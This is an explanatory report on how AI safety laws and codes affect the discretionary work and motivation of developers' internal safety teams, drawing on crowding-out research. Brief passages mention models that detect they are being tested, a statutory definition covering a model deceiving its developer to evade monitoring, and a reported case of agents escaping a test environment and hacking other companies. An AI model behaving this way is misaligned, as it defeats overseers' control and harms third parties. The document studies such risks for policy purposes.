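# How external AI safety standards affect the work of developers' own safety teams

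## What internal safety teams do and what outside standards ask of them

At companies that develop the most capable AI models, internal safety teams find out whether a model is dangerous, build safeguards around it, and advise on whether to train it further or release it. Much of this work began before any law required it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers began to publish safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of these frameworks, so it has a stake in how their history is told.

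Since then, several governments have imposed requirements on the same work. An external standard is a safety requirement that comes from outside the company, through a law, an official code, an industry body or a public accord. Required work is safety work that an external standard obliges the company to do, and discretionary work is safety work that staff do without such an obligation. A new standard usually increases required work. It may also increase discretionary work, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and reading the standard is not enough to tell which.

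### The work itself

A dangerous-capability test starts from a threat model, a description of how a model could lead to severe harm. Staff work out which abilities the model would need to do so, set a threshold, and test whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

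The tests vary a good deal. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A low score on any of these tests is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Doing so takes skill, and only seven of the twelve frameworks commit the developer to it.

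Safety staff also attack their own company's safeguards, to find the prompts and tricks that get past them before outsiders do. They monitor models during training and in use. They help protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without any safeguards. Then they write up the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that leads up to the decision on release. The public usually sees a "system card", a report that accompanies the model and summarises the results, often without much detail on how the testers reached them.

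Research is the easiest part of the job to overlook, because no single release depends on it. But teams need it to replace tests that go out of date. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned in an open statement that models now detect so much about their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them without the models recognizing it. If he is right, a team that only repeats last year's tests will learn less from them each year, however carefully it runs them. At present, developing new tests is mostly discretionary work.

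Outside evaluators cannot easily make up for a weak internal team. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a standard several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

### Where the team gets its influence

Safety findings matter only if they can change a decision, and formal power to delay is one of several ways a safety team can make that happen. Nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Meta's, for instance, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if no mitigation will bring the risk down. OpenAI's framework also requires an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, to approve threat models, which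 gives the group power over what counts as dangerous. The companies set these commitments themselves, and an employee who invokes a halting condition needs somebody senior to agree that it has been met.

Expertise helps a safety team influence decisions, because few executives can judge a biology trial and they depend on people who can. When the team's advice would delay a launch, whether the company follows it depends on leadership's backing. Shared norms also help. If most engineers think that no model should ship before its tests are finished, the safety team rarely has to ask for a delay.

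Finally, staff can resign or speak publicly. Selsam published his warning as an OpenAI researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, told NPR that developers hold "all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators. This option probably has most of its effect before anyone uses it, because a manager who expects a public resignation has a reason to listen earlier.

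Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these matters at a given company. Only formal power is written down, which makes it the easiest for a legislature to regulate. A standard could strengthen or weaken the others without ever mentioning them.

### What the standards require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the American state laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the review of risk assessments before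 release or extensive internal use, outside assessment, security of the weights, and internal governance.

The important words are "how it approaches". California does not set the thresholds, choose the tests or give anyone on the safety team a veto. A law of this type is a management-based rule, one that obliges a company to write its own plan for managing a risk and to follow it. A prescriptive rule, by contrast, lays down which measures the company must take. SB 53 has some fixed duties too:

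- A report must accompany each new model, with summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, the state's Office of Emergency Services must receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of the models.
- The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
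- Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns, and no frontier developer may retaliate against those who make protected reports.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and a large developer can incur it by breaking its own framework. (Anthropic has written a compliance document for the law that is separate from its own safety policy.)

Two definitions in SB 53 determine how much safety work stays discretionary. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Work on smaller harms therefore falls outside the framework duty. Theft of the weights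 or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Most near misses fall outside this definition, although a safety team would hope to learn from them before anyone is seriously harmed.

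Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill was not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that later amendments brought it into line with California's law, SB 53. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It still differs from SB 53 in a few ways that matter to a safety team. The framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", and incident reports are due within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting requirements, so the required work may grow without another vote of the legislature. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and the amended article contains no whistleblower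 section.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The enrolled text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. The framework duty and a yearly independent audit start on 1 January 2028. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the whistleblower rules resemble California's.

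Under the Illinois law, the auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. Statutes rarely require an outsider to examine the authority of safety staff, though this one does not say how much authority is enough. The audit checks compliance and need not involve new tests of the models, so the law does not quite contradict NPR's autumn 2026 report that no law mandates third-party evaluations.

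The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk and is more specific than the American laws on some points. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories also undertake to assign clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, and risk assessors with enough independence. These provisions come closest to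 addressing the informal sources of influence described above.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has no legal force. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits each company to internal controls on its models, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Each company also agrees to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories said only that legislation may make sense over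 time. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with many of the same elements.

According to Crowell & Moring, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in October 2026, create a process to validate AI auditors. By that description, the laws affect an internal safety team only indirectly, through the quality of the outside auditors who inspect its work.

The table lists these requirements with the tasks they affect. The last column gives METR's counts of the twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

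| Requirement | Source | Internal task it touches | Did developers already do it voluntarily? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework with capability thresholds or risk tiers | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 from 2028; EU code | Threat models and dangerous-capability tests | Mostly: 12 had frameworks, 9 with capability thresholds |
| Apply mitigations that match the assessed risk | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 from 2028; EU code | Building and attacking safeguards | Yes, on paper: 12 |
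| Secure the model weights | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 from 2028; EU code | Security work | Yes, on paper: 11 |
| Review risk assessments before release | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 from 2028; EU code | Advice on release | Mostly: 9 had conditions for halting deployment |
| Publish a report with each new model | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Risk reports | Often, as system cards of uneven detail |
| Send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Monitoring and risk reports | Not among the common elements METR lists |
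| Report critical incidents by a deadline | SB 53 (15 days); RAISE Act and SB 315 (72 hours) | Monitoring and incident response | Not among the common elements METR lists |
| Undergo outside audit or evaluation | SB 315 from 2028 (yearly); Accord | Record-keeping and internal controls | Partly: all 12 had some accountability measure, seldom as demanding |
| Give staff a protected channel for concerns | SB 53; SB 315 | Raising problems | At some companies, Anthropic among them |
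| Assign responsibility and resources, and promote a risk culture | EU code | The team's standing and budget | Partly, and hard to verify from outside |
| Empower an internal team and name a board committee | Accord | Authority and access to the board | Partly: many had teams, with varying authority |
| Validate AI auditors | SB 813 and AB 1405 | None directly | No |

The larger developers had already promised to do much of the required work. California's legislature found in the statute that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, SB 53, writing that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Most of what the state laws add is obligations to outsiders, such as filings, deadlines and, in Illinois, audits.

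The last column is probably too generous, because METR counted written commitments, and a company can commit to a test and then do it badly. By December 2025, California had already enacted SB 53 and the EU code had been out for five months, so some developers may have revised their frameworks with the law in mind.

Using voluntary practice as the baseline has another problem. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, the fair comparison is with the smaller amount of safety work that competition would have left, and a law that only copies existing practice could still do a lot of good. Anthropic has an interest in binding its rivals to what it already does, and it gave no evidence in its statement that any developer was about to cut back. But the argument is sensible, and a simple comparison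 of safety work before and after the law would miss this effect.

### Crowding out and complementing

An external standard crowds out discretionary work when it reduces that work, or the motivation, authority or openness behind it. It complements discretionary work when it increases that work or makes it more effective. In both cases, the standard must cause the change. If a company cuts its safety team for lack of money in the same year that a law takes effect, the cut does not count as crowding out.

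A standard can crowd out four different things, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

Rewards, penalties and controls can change people's own wish to do something, an effect called motivation crowding. Suppose a researcher spends her evenings looking for new ways past a safeguard because she thinks the work matters. Once a statute lists the tests required of her company, she may come to treat the list as the whole job. She may also become more motivated, if she takes the law as a sign that the public values what she does.

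Writing the summaries of internal-use risk that outside standards ask for takes time away from testing, because the people who can write them competently are largely the people who ran the assessments. A company can solve this by hiring more people, if it wants to and can find them.

Authority is the team's power to change a decision. Before a standard exists, people at a release meeting argue about whether the model is safe enough, and safety staff are the obvious people to ask. Afterwards they may argue about whether the release complies, which is a question for lawyers. Researchers then have less influence when their concern falls outside the framework, but more when it falls inside, because they can point out that the company would be breaking the law. It is unclear how much more, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to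 face it.

Openness is the willingness of staff to write down what they think and share it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious legal department might remove most statements that anyone could call false from risk reports. The statute exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should limit such editing. Its protections for staff who report dangers encourage openness.

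One standard can do several of these things at once. A yearly audit might take weeks away from research but also give the head of safety direct access to the board. Whether the audit is worthwhile depends on what research the team would have done in that time.

### The displacement ratio

For the time component, at least, it is possible to be quantitative. Define the displacement ratio as the number of discretionary staff-weeks lost per required staff-week added:

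D = (discretionary staff-weeks lost) ÷ (required staff-weeks added)

The change in total safety work equals (1 − D) times the required weeks added. At D = 0, staff do the required work on top of everything they did before. At D = 1, each required week replaces a discretionary one (full displacement), so the total stays the same. A D above 1 would mean that the standard had reduced the total. A negative D means that discretionary work has grown as well (complementing).

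Suppose a team of 20 people has 260 staff-weeks in a quarter, and a new law adds 24 weeks of reporting. If the company hires enough help that research falls by only 6 weeks, D (research weeks lost per reporting week added) is 0.25 and total safety work rises by 18 weeks. If the law persuades management to expand the team so that research grows by 12 weeks, D is −0.5 and the total rises by 36 weeks. If the company hires nobody and nobody works longer hours, the total is fixed and D is 1 whatever the law requires, so D reflects the company's hiring budget more than the design of the standard.

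Because teams already did much of the work that standards now require, the count should use the same list of covered tasks for the periods before and after a standard takes effect. Required weeks added are the increase in time spent on listed tasks, and discretionary weeks lost are the decrease in time spent on everything else. Suppose a team spent 10 weeks a quarter on capability tests by choice, and a law now requires exactly those tests. Both figures are zero because the team's work hasn't changed, so there is no ratio to compute. Without a fixed list, the same 10 weeks could be counted as both discretionary weeks lost and required weeks added, which would wrongly suggest full displacement.

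The displacement ratio measures how much work a standard displaces, not how valuable that work was. It counts a week spent reformatting last quarter's risk summary the same as a week spent discovering that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A standard with a ratio of only 0.1 could do serious harm if the lost tenth was the research that would have found the next danger. Even a ratio of 1 could be an improvement if the standard replaced projects of little value with tests that someone should already have been running.

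## Predicting whether a rule will weaken or strengthen staff motivation

A standard can change how people work as well as how long. A researcher who wants to find flaws in a model will probably find more in a week than one who wants to finish a checklist. Motivation crowding theory is meant to predict when an outside rule will weaken or strengthen researchers' desire to find flaws.

The idea goes back to Richard Titmuss, a British social scientist. In *The Gift Relationship*, published at the start of the 1970s, he argued that paying people for blood could make them less willing to give it, because they would start to see donation as a market transaction. Few economists believed him. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) think the doubts were reasonable at the time, because there was little hard evidence that values influenced behaviour much, and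 even less that incentives eroded them.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey later generalized the idea to cover regulation as well as payment. Intrinsic motives lead people to do something because they enjoy it or feel they ought to. In Frey's account, an outside intervention weakens these motives if people experience it as coercive, and can strengthen them if they experience it as support. A rule backed by penalties usually leaves people less freedom than a subsidy does, so it should carry a greater risk of crowding out intrinsic motives.

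### Direct and indirect effects

Economists usually assume that an incentive changes costs and benefits but leaves people's values alone. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drop that assumption and divide the result of an incentive into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

An incentive's direct effect is the change in behaviour it would produce if people's values stayed the same. Its indirect effect comes from changing those values, and crowding out means that this effect is negative. If the indirect effect outweighs the direct one, people do less of what the incentive was meant to encourage, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call strong crowding out.

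A simplified version of their model gives a person's effort as:

effort = s + λ₀ × (1 + λc + λm × s)

Here s is the strength of the incentive, and λ₀ is the effort that the person's values would produce without one. The term λc is the proportion of that effort she gains or loses because an incentive exists, whatever its size, and λm is the proportion she gains or loses with each further unit of incentive.

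Suppose a researcher does 10 hours of extra safety testing a week because she thinks it matters, so λ₀ is 10. A new rule then penalises people who skip tests. The penalty would make someone who didn't care about safety at all do 2 hours a week, so s is 2. But she resents the rule, and its existence reduces her motivation by 30 percent (λc = −0.3, with λm at zero). She now does 2 + 7 = 9 hours. The direct effect is +2 hours, the indirect effect is −3, and the total is −1.

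With a stronger penalty (s = 5), she would work 12 hours, more than she would without the rule. A weak penalty is the worst choice in this example because it damages her motivation as much as a strong one but produces less work.

Suppose a colleague of hers does only 2 extra hours a week. The weak penalty raises his total to 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 hours, so the same rule that reduces her hours increases his. In a team of twelve with seven people like her and five like him, the losses and gains cancel exactly. A more committed team would lose hours overall.

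The model assumes that the penalty applies to the task the researcher was already doing by choice, but AI safety standards often apply to other tasks. If she spends her 10 hours on research that no standard requires, the rule has no direct effect on that research, and she does 3 hours less of it. A standard could therefore increase required testing while crowding out discretionary work.

Real experiments usually show milder effects than this. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalyse one by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, in which 192 German students could contribute to a common project. Without a bonus, a purely selfish player would have given 25 units, and the students gave 37 on average. With a high bonus for the largest contributor, a selfish player would have given 50, and the students gave 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the part that came from the students' values shrank from 12 units to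 about 3. A low bonus made no significant difference.

Their survey covers fifty studies, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Crowding out was more common, but 31 percent of the studies showed crowding in, where the incentive strengthened people's values. These figures don't measure how often either happens in ordinary economic life, because the experimenters mostly chose situations in which values were likely to matter. Work on an AI safety team is probably one of those situations.

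### Late parents and forced transfers

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centres, selected at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about $380. The other four centres had no fine.

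Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. While it was in force, they averaged about 16. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and over the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents new information. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they could not rule out that the centre would exclude their child. Once it announced a small fine, they had reason to believe that nothing worse would follow. Parents still knew this after the fine ended, which also explains why lateness stayed high.

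The paper's title points to another explanation. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes it as turning the extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late could now feel they were paying for a service. If this is right, the way an authority presents a penalty matters a lot, whereas keeping a serious sanction in reserve matters more if the information explanation is right.

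A French city that later fined late parents did not see lateness rise as it had in Haifa. The city had included parents in a working group on the policy and justified the fine by the burden on staff. It scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and could exclude a child as a last resort. The two cases differed in too many ways to tell which differences mattered. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that fines generally backfire, and they expect that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual.

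SB 53 resembles the Haifa notice in that an executive who once feared an unpredictable public reaction to a broken safety promise now knows the largest fine the state can impose. However, the parents in Haifa thought the fine was the worst that could happen to them, while a company that breaks a safety promise may still face a public reaction on top of the fine.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) tests the effect of control without a fine. In their laboratory experiment, one player received 120 points and decided how many to pass to a second player, who gained two points for each one passed. Before the first player decided, the second player could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 10 points in one version. A selfish first player would pass nothing if free and 10 if forced, so imposing the minimum should earn the second player more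 points.

In that version, players passed about 23 points on average when they were free to choose and about 17.5 when they faced the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. It seems plausible that a safety researcher would react the same way, but in the experiment one person chose to control another. A legislature that sets the same minimum for every developer gives the staff of any one company less reason to feel singled out.

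### Regulation and the motives of business leaders

Neither experiment involved a regulated company. *Government regulation, business leaders' motivations and environmental performance of SMEs* (Graafland and Bovenberg, 2019) comes closer. It uses a 2011 survey of 2,373 small and medium-sized firms in 12 European countries. The firms had 22 full-time employees on average, and each firm's director answered the questions. Directors rated how far personal satisfaction and a sense of responsibility led them to take voluntary social and environmental measures. They also said whether the law or the firm's own initiative had done more to reduce its energy use, water use and waste. Graafland and Bovenberg measured environmental performance by whether the firm set targets and reported on them.

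They then estimated the direct and indirect effects separately, in standard deviations. Directors who credited the law had intrinsic motivation 0.28 lower than directors who credited their own initiative. Each unit of motivation was associated with 0.75 more voluntary initiative, and each unit of initiative with 0.43 better performance. Multiplying the three gives an indirect effect of −0.09. Weaker commercial motives, such as protecting the firm's reputation, added an indirect effect of −0.03. The direct effect of regulation was +0.10, so the total effect was −0.02, which is practically zero.

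The result was different when Graafland and Bovenberg compared firms that credited the law with firms that named neither cause, most of which had probably made no cuts. The indirect effect almost disappeared, and the total effect was +0.09. They conclude that regulation helps only where motivation is already low, and they recommend minimum requirements that force the laggards to improve and leave committed firms free to do more. If the same holds for AI, a law would do the most good at the developers who care least about safety.

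The data do not support so firm a conclusion. Firms in the same country and industry face much the same laws, so the survey mostly compares directors who credit the law for their firm's improvements with directors who credit themselves, rather than regulated firms with unregulated ones. Directors who credit themselves would probably report stronger motives even if regulation had no effect on motivation. Graafland and Bovenberg checked for this kind of reverse causation by using the proportion of women managers as an independent influence on motivation, and found no sign of it. But the check works only if that proportion has no other connection with how directors explain their firm's improvements. Across the whole sample, intrinsic motivation and regulation had no significant relationship. Only 3.7 percent of the companies that received the survey responded.

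Graafland and Bovenberg chose to study small firms because the owner's values largely determine what such a firm does. They expect less crowding out in large companies, and the biggest AI developers have thousands of employees.

### What staff infer from a rule

Despite these weaknesses, the evidence suggests considering what staff will think a proposed standard implies about them, since people seem to react to this. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as in the previous year. The commissioner then cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that many firefighters were angry and that some gave up their habit of working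 even when hurt or unwell.

An AI standard could strengthen or weaken a safety team's motivation. Researchers who have struggled to get computing time would have good reason to welcome the European code's promise of enough resources for people who manage risk. The same researchers might resent an audit if the auditor assumed they were hiding something, though much depends on how inspectors behave. Graafland and Bovenberg also mention the argument that regulation can crowd in motivation, because a conscientious company finds it easier to act on its values when the law makes its competitors spend money too.

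A rule's effect also depends on whether people still see the work as a duty. Suppose a manager used to approve a test because he thought it would be wrong to release the model without it. Once a law penalizes skipping the test, he may start to compare the penalty with the cost of a delay. A regulator can make this less likely by explaining what harm the test prevents, as the French city did with its fines.

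It is less clear whether people need to help write the rule. Graafland and Bovenberg cite a study of three Colombian villages in which weakly enforced government rules led people to take more from a shared resource. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a later experiment with rural Colombians in which a small fine imposed from outside seemed to strengthen restraint. Villagers took 44 percent less than self-interest would predict when there was no fine, and 55 percent less than it would predict when there was one. Graafland and Bovenberg also cite an experiment by Abatayo and Lynham that found no difference between rules a group made for itself and rules outsiders imposed.

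Participation may still be worthwhile because the people who do the work know which rules would be useless. A management-based rule does not guarantee participation. The company's lawyers may write the safety plan and hand it to the safety team, who will then see it as somebody else's rule.

### From parents to salaried specialists

White House staff are a closer comparison than day-care parents for people who test AI systems for a living. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with the economist Thomas Schelling's recollection of working on the White House staff in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran into the evening and resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody objected because everyone felt the work was important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings almost disappeared.

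The officials may have lost motivation because the order put a price on weekends they had given up gladly. But the cause could equally have been the budget, since Saturday meetings had been free for whoever called them and after the order they cost money. If so, the staff might have been as willing as ever, and the chairman might have stopped asking.

The same ambiguity arises at an AI developer. Laws such as SB 53 put obligations on the company, so a researcher who skips a test will not be fined. She experiences the law through management's response, which could be a bigger budget or new forms to fill in. The same statute could easily strengthen motivation at one developer and weaken it at another.

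A safety researcher's reasons for doing the work also matter. Safety researchers often choose the job out of conviction, so they have more motivation to lose, and several experiments have found stronger crowding out among people with stronger values. But a researcher who tests a model because she fears it could help someone make a pathogen will still have that fear after the law passes. Crowding out seems more likely when people value the work for the freedom it gives them, or for the credit they get for doing more than they must. Privacy officers in large companies are a better comparison than parents, because their job is also to press a legal and ethical concern on colleagues with other priorities.

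Managers' motivation probably matters more than that of individual safety staff, because managers decide how many people the team has, how much computing power it gets and whether a launch waits for its findings. If everyone on a team of 20 stopped doing two unpaid hours a week, the team would lose 520 hours in a quarter, or 13 staff-weeks of 40 hours. Management would remove as much by leaving one post empty for that quarter. The loss of enthusiasm might do more harm than the lost hours alone, because an uninterested researcher is less likely to follow up a strange result.

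Rules can also crowd out managers' motives, including commercial ones. A developer that publishes a careful safety framework when few others do may attract customers and recruits. Once the law requires every large developer to publish one, the framework no longer sets the company apart, and the company has less reason to spend more on it than the law requires. Graafland and Bovenberg found a similar pattern among the directors who credited the law. In their other comparison, however, regulation was associated with stronger commercial motives, and they suggest that those directors may have learned from it that environmental measures could be profitable.

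### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI staff would be unlikely to ask for outside rules if they generally saw them as a sign of distrust. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to control the systems, and that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

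*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves 70 of the signatories' comments from the day of publication, and several concern the conditions for safety work inside their own companies. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to constrain companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said that the pace puts pressure on them to cut corners on safety. People who think this expect what the model calls crowding in, because a rule that also binds competitors could make it easier for them to do the job they already want to do.

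Employees of AI developers do not all want the same thing from regulation, as The Decoder noted. A standard that pleased one of them might well irritate another. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate binding oversight. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said his endorsement was conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

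The signatories also chose themselves, and they were a small minority of staff. Andrew Trask compared the list with LinkedIn headcounts on the evening of publication. By his count, which thezvi quotes, signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. The number of signatories kept growing and stood at 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Staff who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names.

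Safety staff signed the letter, including OpenAI's head of safety and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, but so did recruiters and sales staff. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the list includes senior executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so an employee who signed it was not necessarily defying management. The timing probably also helped attract signatures. OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

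The letter is mainly about the pace of AI development. It contains no call for audits, reporting deadlines or any other standard for the signatories' own teams, and people who want a government to restrain the industry may not want their own work inspected. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in his comment that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and will at some point need more time. A slower pace would give them that time, whereas a new reporting duty might take some of it away.

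## Choosing between detailed rules and plans the company writes itself

A legislature that wants AI developers to test for some danger can specify the test, set the result it wants, or require each developer to write its own plan. The choice largely determines how much a safety team has to use its own judgment. It also affects how much paperwork the team produces, which can easily be greatest when companies write their own plans.

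### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage they target. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls technology-based, target acting by requiring particular equipment or steps. Outcome-based rules, which it calls performance-based, target output, for instance by setting a limit on some harm. Management-based rules target planning.

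Under a prescriptive rule, internal staff carry out decisions the regulator has already made. An outcome-based rule lets them choose their methods as long as the result is good enough. Under a management-based rule, they also identify the hazards, and the regulator checks whether they have planned for them properly.

American meat inspection has used more than one of these forms. Federal inspectors have long checked carcasses in processing plants by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a management-based rule called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each meat or poultry firm must list what could contaminate the food at each stage of its own process and find the points where it can prevent this. The firm sets a limit at each of these points, such as a minimum cooking temperature,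 and decides how often to check it. If a reading falls outside the limit, the firm has to find the cause and keep any contaminated food off the market.

Food companies set the limits in their safety plans themselves and do not need approval in advance. But government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a company breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food. The American state laws on AI require roughly this kind of plan but don't provide for inspectors to test the model and see whether the plan has worked.

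Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in company-written plans. The people who know most about the risks make the decisions. They are more likely to find a rule reasonable, and therefore follow it, if their own company wrote it, and they are free to look for better methods. The approach should work best where companies differ a lot and regulators have trouble measuring the harm. Harm from AI is clearly hard to measure. It is less clear that developers differ enough to need separate plans, since only a dozen or so publish safety frameworks and those frameworks have much in common.

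A regulator also has to judge whether a plan amounts to good management, which has no precise definition. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to produce results significant or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on them to protect the environment. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe presumably needs to be at least as reliable as one meant to protect the environment.

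Rules that make a company disclose information are harder to classify. Coglianese and Lazer count them as a basic form of management-based rule if their purpose is to make managers notice a problem and change what they do. California's requirement that developers regularly send the state summaries of risk from internal use of their models could have this effect, but only if a manager with the power to act reads each summary before it goes out.

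### A rule on biological misuse, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table gives three versions of the rule, with invented numbers.

| Form | What the rule requires | What the safety team does | What it does only by choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptive | Before release, run a listed test of 300 questions. If the model answers more than 60 percent correctly, install a listed set of filters. | Runs the test, records the score and installs the filters | Looks for dangers that the questions miss |
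| Outcome-based | Do not release a model that raises novices' success rate on set laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points. | Builds whatever safeguards it likes, then runs a trial with novices | Studies how the model helps experts, or helps with other tasks |
| Management-based | Work out how the model could help with a biological weapon, set thresholds, choose tests and safeguards, and revise the plan every year. | Writes the threat model, designs the tests and argues for the thresholds | Whatever the plan leaves out |

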